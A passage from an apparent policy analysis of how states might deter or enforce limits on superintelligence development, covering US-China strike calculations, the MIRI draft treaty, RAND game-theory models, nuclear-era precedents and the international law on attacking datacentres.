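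| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | C | If the feared disaster is domination (L = 100) | If it is as bad as nuclear war (L = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 20 | 40% | 4% |
| 3% | 40 | 80% | 8% |
| 5% | 60 | Never | 12% |

A leader who fears domination would need to be nearly certain of it before accepting a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war, and would not accept a 5 per cent risk on any evidence. A leader who fears extinction would accept a 5 per cent risk on fairly weak evidence. This difference explains much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky, who thought allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, and his critics. It also makes a threat to strike a nuclear power most believable from leaders who fear extinction, but no American or Chinese leader has clearly expressed that fear as a reason to use force.

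Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr conclude that the threat isn't credible. They point to the number of targets in each country, and they doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. In Mazarr's account, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might attack because it had misread something.

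These objections are in tension, because a rival has no reason to be paranoid about a threat that isn't credible enough to deter anyone. But Rehman and his colleagues can fairly answer that a threat too weak to stop a determined rival may still be frightening enough to cause a panic. In the strike calculation, that would happen if p were low for years and then jumped after a single alarming report.

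Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and its rivals would be protecting a balance of power. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, yet governments later organised their defences around it.

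Changed attitudes would make an attack less politically damaging, because allies might support it and voters might forgive it. The risk of retaliation would fall much less, because the country under attack would have its own view of who was the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran couldn't retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

Their better answer is that states would start with sabotage rather than missiles. Cyber agencies already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, and a covert operation does little harm to the state that sponsors it. If quiet sabotage had a C of 1 and averted the disaster one time in ten, it would be worthwhile whenever p was above 0.1, which is half the threshold for an airstrike that carried no risk of nuclear war. Rivals should therefore expect sabotage. But it would fail to avert the disaster nine times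 out of ten, and a developer with enough at stake would carry on. The United States and China can each believably threaten to disrupt the other's AI projects, but a threat to stop them is much harder to believe.

### A proposal to rehearse the decision

In August 2026, a report on AGI and the superpowers by Jacob Stokes of CNAS brought the question closer to official planning. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what the two governments would then face. He does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive. The report drew headlines about bombing China. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented it as a plan to flatten the competition and wrongly wrote that it assumes AGI is inevitable.

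Stokes divides the contest into four phases. Both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is about to reach it, then only one has it, and finally both do. In the two middle phases, the country that is behind could launch military strikes. Stokes has in mind a Chinese breakthrough that would surprise Washington, since American models are currently some months ahead. He considers strikes on the datacentres that train or run the Chinese system, including preventive strikes before it is finished. Once the system was finished, bombing couldn't destroy every copy, but it could destroy chips and so reduce the number of copies China could run.

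He recommends an exercise in which the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others would work out what evidence would justify an attack, which sites they would hit and with what weapons, and how likely a general war would be. The CNAS report also recommends better tracking of the chips and other inputs that AGI would need, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. It warns that the four phases may blur together if nobody can see AGI emerging. Officials might then not know which phase they were in or whether the condition for a strike had been met.

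RAND has been running a series of similar exercises in which participants face an acute national security or economic crisis involving advanced AI, with someone playing the president's national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, "Two Moonshots". Stokes's version would be more useful for deterrence if serving officials took part, because they would have to put figures on quantities like s and C. They might also discover that they would never order the strike, and it would be better to learn that before making a threat.

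William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called it the height of recklessness to strike datacentres over how China might use them in future. He warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China could claim the same right to bomb American datacentres. Stokes's logic would let China claim that right, and China is currently behind.

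The Chinese response is better evidence of whether the threat would be believed. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It warns that if governments may label such infrastructure a strategic threat, any country's power grid or chip factory could be next. It dismisses the idea as a fantasy, but also stresses how close CNAS is to the US government and says the idea could become policy.

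The editorial suggests that a think-tank paper can slightly raise a rival's estimate of the danger while requiring almost nothing of the US government, though Beijing may simply have found the report useful as propaganda. The same paper could also persuade Beijing to bury its datacentres or prepare strikes of its own. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, calls talk of bombing datacentres irresponsible and says it is taking hold in capitals around the world. He expects the temptation to go to war first to grow as more governments come to see AGI as a permanent strategic advantage.

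### Ways to make a threat believable

Cold War strategists knew that a rational leader might not carry out a nuclear threat, and they looked for ways to make it believable anyway. Each method changes one term in the strike calculation. Most were designed for acts that everybody could see, such as an army crossing a border.

#### Public commitment

A leader who makes a threat in public suffers politically for backing down. Fearon developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "audience costs". If backing down would lower the enforcer's payoff by 6, the enforcer attacks rather than accept the project whenever s × p × L is above 4. In the original example, the required p falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

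The size of these costs is uncertain. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans approved less of a president who made a threat and then backed down than of one who never made it. But in a 2011 study of historical crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders usually avoided such clear commitments, and that the public cared more about the outcome than about consistency.

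A leader who failed to enforce a red line on training runs could avoid the political damage even more easily. Television showed the world the victims of the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, so the public knew that Assad had crossed President Obama's line. Few voters would ever see evidence of a forbidden training run. A president who didn't want to act could say the intelligence was unclear, and often that would be true. A public threat can also make the target government more stubborn, because its leaders would have to back down in front of their own people.

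#### Prepared forces

A state can spend money on the means of attack before it needs them. This raises s, lowers the remaining cost of attacking, and shows that the state is serious. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy moved troops and aircraft to Florida, where Soviet intelligence could see them.

Bombers and missiles could signal a threat to datacentres, though a rival might not be able to tell that they were meant for that purpose. Cyberweapons are much harder to display, because an attacker who proves that it has broken into a rival's training cluster also shows the rival what to fix. The United States and China could each have a very effective means of sabotage that does not deter the other, because the other doesn't know about it.

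#### Automatic responses

An enforcer can also try to make its threat believable by giving up the choice not to respond. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but the attack would have killed American soldiers, and no president could easily have stayed out of the war. Datacentres offer no obvious equivalent, since a country can carry out a training run in Virginia or Inner Mongolia without attacking anyone's troops.

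A law could make the response automatic. In 1994 the US Congress required sanctions against any country that tested a nuclear bomb, except the recognised nuclear powers. India tested in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions within days. Pakistan saw this and still tested later that month. Congress began easing the sanctions that summer, partly to protect American wheat sales. The threat was believable, but Pakistan valued matching India more than avoiding the sanctions.

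An automatic military response to an alarm would be reckless as long as most alarms may be false. Automatically halting chip deliveries would be safer, because the enforcer could resume them after a mistake.

#### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. A leader who would never choose nuclear war might still take steps that each create a small risk of one, until the other side gives way. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba worked partly like this. It couldn't remove the missiles already on the island, but every day it lasted risked a clash at sea that neither leader wanted.

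Suppose a limited step costs 5 directly and carries a 1 per cent risk of a war costing 1,000, so that C is 15. Here s, the chance that the target gives way, is again 0.5. With p at 0.4 and L at 100, the left side is 20, which exceeds C, so the step is worth taking. A deliberate war, with a C of 1,000, would never be worth starting. If the enforcer repeated the limited step every month for six months, the total risk of war would reach about 6 per cent.

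Cyberattacks suit this method in one respect, because nobody fully controls them. In 2017 the Russian NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. An attack on a datacentre's power supply could likewise spread to a hospital or a military base.

But the method needs time for the risk to build up, and a training run may have only weeks left. The target can also respond by finishing the run sooner. The risk falls on both countries, so the advantage goes to whichever will accept more of it. A government that thinks its survival depends on its AI project may be willing to accept a great deal of risk.

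### When the enforcer is racing too

The United States and China are best able to enforce a red line, and both are training advanced AI themselves. How this affects the threat's credibility depends on which disaster the enforcer says it fears.

If the enforcer fears that humans will lose control of AI, stopping the rival removes only part of the danger, because its own project is also dangerous. Suppose each country's project has an independent 40 per cent chance of ending in a disaster for everyone. The total chance is then 64 per cent, and an attack that works half the time reduces it to 52 per cent. If the disaster counts as a loss of 100, the attack gains the enforcer 12, compared with 20 if it had no project of its own. If the enforcer's own project had a 60 per cent chance of disaster, the gain would be 8, less than the enforcer would lose by attacking.

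The enforcer's behaviour is also evidence about its beliefs. If a government says superintelligence could kill everyone while its own companies hurry to build it, the rival has reason to conclude that the government doesn't believe its own warning. The government could reply that it trusts its own engineers more, but the rival will say the same about its engineers.

If the enforcer mainly fears domination, racing makes its threat more believable, because stopping the rival would also protect its own lead. Suppose that lead is worth 20. An attack that works half the time then adds 10, so even with p at 0.1 the total is 15 and the enforcer attacks. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly.

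If the enforcer is racing, the rival no longer has a good reason to comply. Suppose that crossing the line gives the rival a 30 per cent chance of gaining 100 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 50 to punishment. It loses 10 on average, so it would comply if it lost nothing by doing so. But with the enforcer racing, complying might carry a 30 per cent chance of being dominated, a loss of 100. The rival would then lose 30 on average by complying, so it would cross the line even though it fully believes the threat.

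Beijing has reason to suspect that the United States would use a red line to stay ahead in AI. Trump has said that the United States won't slow down, and Bessent wants it to keep its lead. A line that applied only to China would look like a way to win the race, and so would a shared limit that American companies had already passed.

A state outside the race wouldn't have this conflict of interest. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading states' models. Russia has nuclear weapons and little AI lead to protect, so the leading states might believe that it only wanted them to stop. But it couldn't protect either of them from the other. Washington and Beijing could get that protection by accepting the same limit and letting each other check compliance, and they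 would then depend less on the threat of force.

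## Enforcing a line through a treaty

A government that relies on threats alone decides for itself where the line lies, whether its rival has crossed it and how to respond. In a treaty, the two countries would settle these questions before a dispute began. They would accept the same limit, agree on what counts as evidence of a breach, and set penalties that start mild. Other countries would have more reason to support a penalty that the offender had accepted in writing.

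In terms of the earlier calculations, agreeing on what counts as evidence makes a real alarm easier to trust, while mild penalties and outside support reduce what the enforcer stands to lose by responding. A limit that also binds the enforcer makes it safer for others to comply.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, condenses the draft's fifteen articles.

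### Who would decide

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so in practice the draft relies on limits on FLOP and on research. Members must also stop anyone on their territory from building it, and must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members.

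The United States and China govern the agreement by unanimous decision and may remain the only members of its Executive Council. The technical body shares everything it learns with both governments, which also gather information through their own intelligence agencies.

A member that suspects a breach notifies the accused country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the accused must open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, the number the United States first demanded from the Soviet Union for a nuclear test ban. If the Council confirms a violation,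 it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

At best, inspectors would arrive about six days after the complaint. The 10,000-chip cluster from earlier sections would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, twice what the draft allows. The resulting model would still be far smaller than the largest of 2026, so the low limit leaves room for a slow procedure.

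The bigger weakness is the unanimous vote. The United States could block an inspection of an American site or a finding that it had broken the agreement, and China could do the same for its own. The formal process would work least well against the two countries with the most advanced AI. Refusing an inspection would still give the other side some information. Inspectors would already be at every declared site, so a veto would do the most harm at undeclared sites, which challenge inspections are meant to cover.

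### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft treaty covers what members may do to a country or group that is building superintelligence, or is about to. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member with "credible evidence" could take "Protective Actions" by sabotaging the project through a cyberattack, seizing the chips, or destroying them by military force.

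Under the draft, such an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publish a statement naming the targets and the conditions for ending the operation, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased.

However, a single member can decide that the evidence is good enough and attack without prior approval. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Since the Council's decisions must be unanimous, the United States could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would also require the Council to report to a conference of all members, so smaller countries would at least hear the case, although they couldn't overturn the result.

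In the most unusual clause, members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If they kept this promise, attacking would become much less dangerous. In the earlier example, where the enforcer feared domination, a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war meant it had to be 80 per cent sure of disaster before it attacked. If the promise cut the risk to 1 per cent, it would need to be only 40 per cent sure.

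A government that has just broken the agreement's central rule is unlikely to keep a promise to accept the consequences quietly. The clause's main value is probably that it also binds bystanders, whose promises are more believable. China would have agreed in advance not to defend or avenge a third country that the United States struck, and the United States would have agreed to the same if China struck one.

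Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar treaties often do. They spell it out because they think that clarity strengthens deterrence and that written conditions make abuse harder. Their precedents include UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The Security Council approved the sanctions but none of the attacks.

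### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but left everyone else alone, the next-best developer would catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore reserves large numbers of AI chips, and the equipment for making them, for members. MIRI explains in a companion article how this would put pressure on countries that refused to join. They could not easily replace chips that wore out, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members would also forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

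Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. MIRI expects these benefits to persuade most countries with many chips to join, because those countries depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

The treaty is much harder to leave than to join. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. A government that wanted to race would gain nothing by giving notice, so it would be more likely to cheat in secret or expel the inspectors without warning.

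A rival plan would start without the superpowers. Middle powers, countries too weak to win an AI race but rich enough to have influence, would form a coalition that took effect once its members had 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would barely meet both thresholds. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move together from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to attack in self-defence.

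Acting together spreads the retaliation among the participating countries. It also makes the penalties predictable, since each would correspond to a published red line. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join to gain an advantage over the other, which would then be isolated. The plan would use MIRI's monitoring rules, so it differs from MIRI's draft mainly in which countries act first.

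Washington could break up the coalition by offering one member a trade deal and threatening another. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also discourage countries from joining. The coalition's strongest leverage would be the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Without the Netherlands, it could withhold little that American or Chinese AI companies need. Timing is also critical, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach would accept almost any temporary economic loss.

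### When a member would comply

Let q be the chance that other members catch a breach in time to stop it, P the penalty the offender then suffers, and B what it gains if they don't. A member that considers only these consequences complies when

q × P ≥ (1 − q) × B

| Chance of catching the breach in time (q) | Penalty needed | If the gain is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | A quarter of the gain | 25 |
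| 50% | Equal to the gain | 100 |
| 20% | 4 times the gain | 400 |
| 10% | 9 times the gain | 900 |
| 5% | 19 times the gain | 1,900 |

Counting only the breaches noticed in time makes a large difference to q. If monitors notice 90 per cent of breaches, but only a third of those before the training run ends, q is 30 per cent and the penalty has to be more than twice the gain.

Penalties also have a ceiling. Suppose the worst that other members would actually impose is 200. Rearranging the formula shows that q must be at least B/(B + P). For a gain of 100, members need a 33 per cent chance of catching the breach. For a gain of 1,000 they need 83 per cent, and for 10,000 they need 98 per cent. No realistic penalty would deter a government that expects lasting dominance, so the treaty would have to make the breach physically impossible, or very nearly so.

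The draft takes some steps in this direction by requiring American and Chinese inspectors at the site to both approve any run large enough to need monitoring. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or move important datacentres to third countries. They could also dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, but a member that abandoned the agreement could quickly use them to start a forbidden run.

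Each of these options would create a new danger. A switch that let Beijing turn off American datacentres would also be a powerful weapon in any other dispute, and hackers might learn to use it. Governments would probably accept such devices only if they already feared superintelligence more than they feared each other.

If governments did fear superintelligence that much, they might have little wish to cheat. Suppose a government sees a 50 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, which would be worth 100, and a 50 per cent chance of a disaster costing 200. Its expected gain from building superintelligence is −50, so it would comply without any penalty. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a superintelligence treaty would rarely need enforcement if states trusted each other even a little. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives more weight to the risk that leaders would be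 reluctant to use force, which would weaken deterrence. But it adds that leaders alarmed enough to restrain their own developers would probably be alarmed enough to stop another country's.

These arguments are good when every important government fears losing control of its AI, but the problem returns if even one expects to keep control.

### Two models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how the fear of disaster changes what a treaty has to do. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI first. That country receives a payoff of F, and the other receives S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls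 to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating alone is worthwhile when

(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > c

Suppose F is 100, S is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 16. The table gives one country's average payoff for a small and a large risk of catastrophe.

| What happens | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
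| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the other country accelerates | 34 | 14 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, though each would have got 60 if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty needs penalties to solve it. In this example, an expected penalty of more than 6 would be enough to keep both at the normal pace. If members caught one breach in five, the actual penalty would have to exceed 30.

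When c is 30, neither country wants to accelerate alone, but each will if it expects the other to, because 30 is better than 14. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Here the treaty's inspections matter more than its penalties, because each country mainly needs to know that the other is holding back.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 10 and a country earns 1 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If each country must keep the pace it first picks, holding back is stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 14 per cent. This suggests that governments should reach an agreement before AGI seems close. But the example may be too hopeful, since companies often speed up because it earns them more in the short run.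 Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but this works only if it can detect when the other accelerates.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, is more pessimistic. In Root's model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. New "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, whereas repetition can support cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Root finds room for cooperation after adding the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and loss of control. In both models, cooperation depends heavily on how much the two governments fear the technology itself.

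### Punishment by the superintelligence

A country that wins the race to superintelligence may become too powerful for others to punish. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that the superintelligence itself carry out the punishment. Governments, companies and the public would agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligence would probably have read about the agreement in its training data, and if it shared ordinary human values, it might refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it.

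Manheim is right that the punishment for a breach should exceed the gain from it. Under the compliance formula, a penalty equal to the gain deters only if members catch at least half of all breaches in time. His proposal also requires no inspectors or new institutions.

But a government that breaks a treaty to build superintelligence will presumably try to build one that obeys the government. Manheim replies that an AI which ignores promises and norms would be untrustworthy, so its makers would be even more foolish to proceed. The makers may disagree. Suppose they expect to gain 1,000 and see a 10 per cent chance of a punishment that would turn that gain into a loss of 1,000. Their expected gain falls only to 800. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally.

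### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In June 1946 the United States proposed a nuclear treaty under which violators would be certain to face punishment. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. Baruch insisted that punishment also be swift, and that no country be able to protect itself with a veto in the Security Council.

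The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps and the loss of its veto. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out controls afterwards. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report that Baruch's plan was based on, thought the demand for punishment was a mistake. In his view, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, regardless of whether anyone held a veto. His committee had relied on warning instead. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would alert everyone else without gaining much of a lead.

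The MIRI draft avoids Baruch's main mistake by letting Washington and Beijing keep their vetoes in the Council. To compensate, it allows each of them to attack without the Council's approval. Such a treaty may be easier to sign, but in the hardest case, where one of the two breaches it, enforcement would rely on the same threats that would exist without it. Moving datacentres to third countries would be closer to the approach of Acheson's committee.

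The Baruch Plan also suffered from unequal starting points. The Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. China could raise a similar objection to any freeze that left American companies with the best models.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the main model for the MIRI draft. It allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and barred every other member from acquiring them. In return, the others gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament.

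In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, because American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany also did much to keep it down.

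Most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's failures involve countries outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined but left in 2003 with one day's notice, claiming that it had served most of the required three months ten years earlier. Scher and colleagues accept that the UN sanctions after its first nuclear test were not enough to stop it.

Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a good result for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the world has so far survived their having the bomb. A treaty on superintelligence would fail if even one state built it. This is why the MIRI draft goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its model, by denying chips to non-members, attaching heavy consequences to withdrawal and permitting force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause on force. Under it, international inspectors report violations to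 the Security Council, which decides how to respond.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal, a threat to use it is illegal too. A country could therefore break the law by publicly warning that it will bomb a datacentre, even if it never does.

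The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on the use of force. A state may defend itself under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force.

Many lawyers think a state can act in self-defence shortly before an attack lands. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) traces this idea to an 1837 dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, accepted such action only when the need was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time for deliberation. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war also recognises a right to act against imminent attacks.

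A training run is hard to classify as an imminent threat. According to Middle East Eye, a threat is imminent only if there is clear evidence that the other state intends to attack and the defender has little time left to act. A developer that loses control of its AI never intended to attack anyone, and a government that wants dominance may hope to get it without using force. Some American and British lawyers use a looser test, under which a threat can be imminent if the defender is facing its last chance to prevent an attack. The end of a training run could be such a last chance, because nobody can destroy every copy of the finished model. But even under this test, the defender has to show that an attack is coming.

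The nuclear cases support the same conclusion. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Before the 2026 war, an analysis in Just Security, an American journal on law and national security, concluded that a US strike over Iran's damaged nuclear programme would be illegal. Fair Observer judged the strikes that followed almost certainly unlawful, though it acknowledged a narrow and contested legal basis for self-defence before an attack.

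Governments can interpret "imminent" very broadly. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that Iran posed an imminent threat because Israel was about to attack it and Iran would then hit American bases. By that reasoning, a state could create its own right of self-defence by having an ally attack first.

The Security Council has much wider authority. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it can act against any "threat to the peace", even if no one has attacked. It could impose sanctions or authorise force against an AI project. Article 40, set out in Bruxelles2's *The Charter of the United Nations*, lets the Council call for provisional measures while it considers a case, so it could ask a country to pause a training run during an inspection.

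Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto a decision to enforce the treaty, which protects American and Chinese projects. If the United States and China led the treaty, they would be unlikely to veto action against projects elsewhere, but Russia still might.

### When a datacentre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict places the same limits on what each side may attack, even if one side went to war lawfully. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this law to the drone strikes of March 2026. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A datacentre that stores military intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would usually qualify. One that an army will almost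 certainly use in this way may also qualify, but one that only trained a military model in the past does not.

If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) adds that the more civilians depend on a datacentre, the more seriously the attacker has to weigh the harm to them and look for a less destructive method. A cyberattack on particular servers might be one.

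Lawyers disagree about datacentres with both military and civilian customers. The American and Israeli view is that the whole building becomes a target, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it. Both views require the attacker to consider foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example in a hospital that loses its records, but not inconvenience. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) concludes that attacks on datacentres are generally illegal, since a missile cannot hit only the military servers, and that governments should house military computing separately.

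*Clouds of war*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), asks whether technicians who keep a shared datacentre running could lose their protection as civilians.

These rules fit a red line on AI training awkwardly. A datacentre that helps an army choose targets is fairly clearly a lawful target, even if it poses no danger to the wider world. A datacentre where a civilian company is training what might become an uncontrollable superintelligence probably is not, even if it threatens everyone, because the training makes no contribution to military action. The enforcer could argue that the finished model would have military uses, but speculation would not be enough. Article XII also requires members to limit civilian harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm,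 even when the mission requires them.

### Can a treaty authorise force against a non-member?

A treaty generally can't authorize an attack on a country that hasn't joined it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a country that has not consented to it. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a fundamental rule from which no state may depart, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a rule. If a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The United States and China could promise not to object to each other's strikes on a third country, but they couldn't remove that country's right not to be attacked.

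Members, however, can consent to action on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. A member that had accepted Article XII would have a weaker complaint if others disabled its chips. Lawyers would still dispute whether it could withdraw its consent once aircraft were on their way to disable them.

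To get round the problem, Article XII describes Protective Actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a right that states have against members and non-members alike. But a treaty's signatories can't decide for other states what counts as self-defence. If nearly every country joined and acted on the same understanding for years, international law might change. Until then, the legally safest way to act against a non-member would be through the Security Council.

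Governments often use force without clear legal authority, as the United States and Israel did against Iran. But doubts about legality can make an attack harder. Before the 2026 strikes, Britain refused to let American forces launch them from its bases in England and on the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia. An enforcer that needed its allies' bases, intelligence or sanctions to stop a training run could face similar refusals, and would have much less time to overcome them.

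## How enforcement could start a war, and what might prevent it

A government whose AI project is threatened can abandon the project or make it harder to find and destroy. The enforcer hopes for the first response, but many leaders would find the second easier to accept, and it could start a chain of events that ends in a war neither side wanted.

### From a threat to a war

Suppose Washington warns that it will stop any Chinese project in which AI designs its own successors, and Beijing believes the warning. (The roles could be reversed.) China spreads its chips over more sites, moves some underground and stops its researchers from publishing. It might do this even if it planned nothing forbidden, because it couldn't be sure that American analysts would recognise a harmless project.

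If China hides its AI projects, the United States has to decide what the secrecy means. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state which buries its datacentres and refuses to talk gives good evidence of its intentions. But a threat of attack weakens this evidence, because it gives harmless projects a reason to hide too. Suppose 10 of China's 100 large AI projects are forbidden, and 9 of those 10 would hide with or without a threat. Without a threat, perhaps 5 of the 90 harmless projects would also hide, so 9 of the 14 hidden projects, or 64 per cent, would be forbidden. With a threat, 27 of the harmless projects might hide, so only 9 of the 36 hidden projects, or 25 per cent, would be forbidden.

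It would also be in more of a hurry. Suppose one of those 36 projects would do the United States 100 units of harm if it is forbidden and goes ahead. Suppose also that attacking it would do the United States 12 units of harm, and that American spies will know in six months whether it is forbidden.

| | Average gain from attacking now | Average gain from waiting six months |
|---|---|---|
| An attack works 60 per cent of the time, now and later | 3 | 12 |
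| Hardening cuts this to 20 per cent in six months | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a government thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a project is forbidden, and an attack would have a 60 per cent chance of stopping it. Stopping a forbidden project is worth 100 to the government, and any attack does it 12 worth of harm. Attacking now has an expected gain of 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 − 12, or 3. If the government can wait until it knows whether the project is forbidden, and attack only if it is, the expected gain is 0.25 × (0.6 × 100 − 12), or 12. But if the project is about to be hardened against attack, cutting the success rate to 20 per cent, waiting gains only 0.25 × (0.2 × 100 − 12), or 2. Because this is less than 3, a government that would have waited for better evidence now attacks at once, with a 75 per cent chance of hitting a harmless project.

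China also has reason to rush both the construction and the training, because its project is most exposed until the hardening is finished. It may also consider striking American bombers or hackers first. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists such strikes among the ways a state could protect its AI, but warns that they could trigger a major war. Each government then has a reason to strike early because it thinks the other might, which Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

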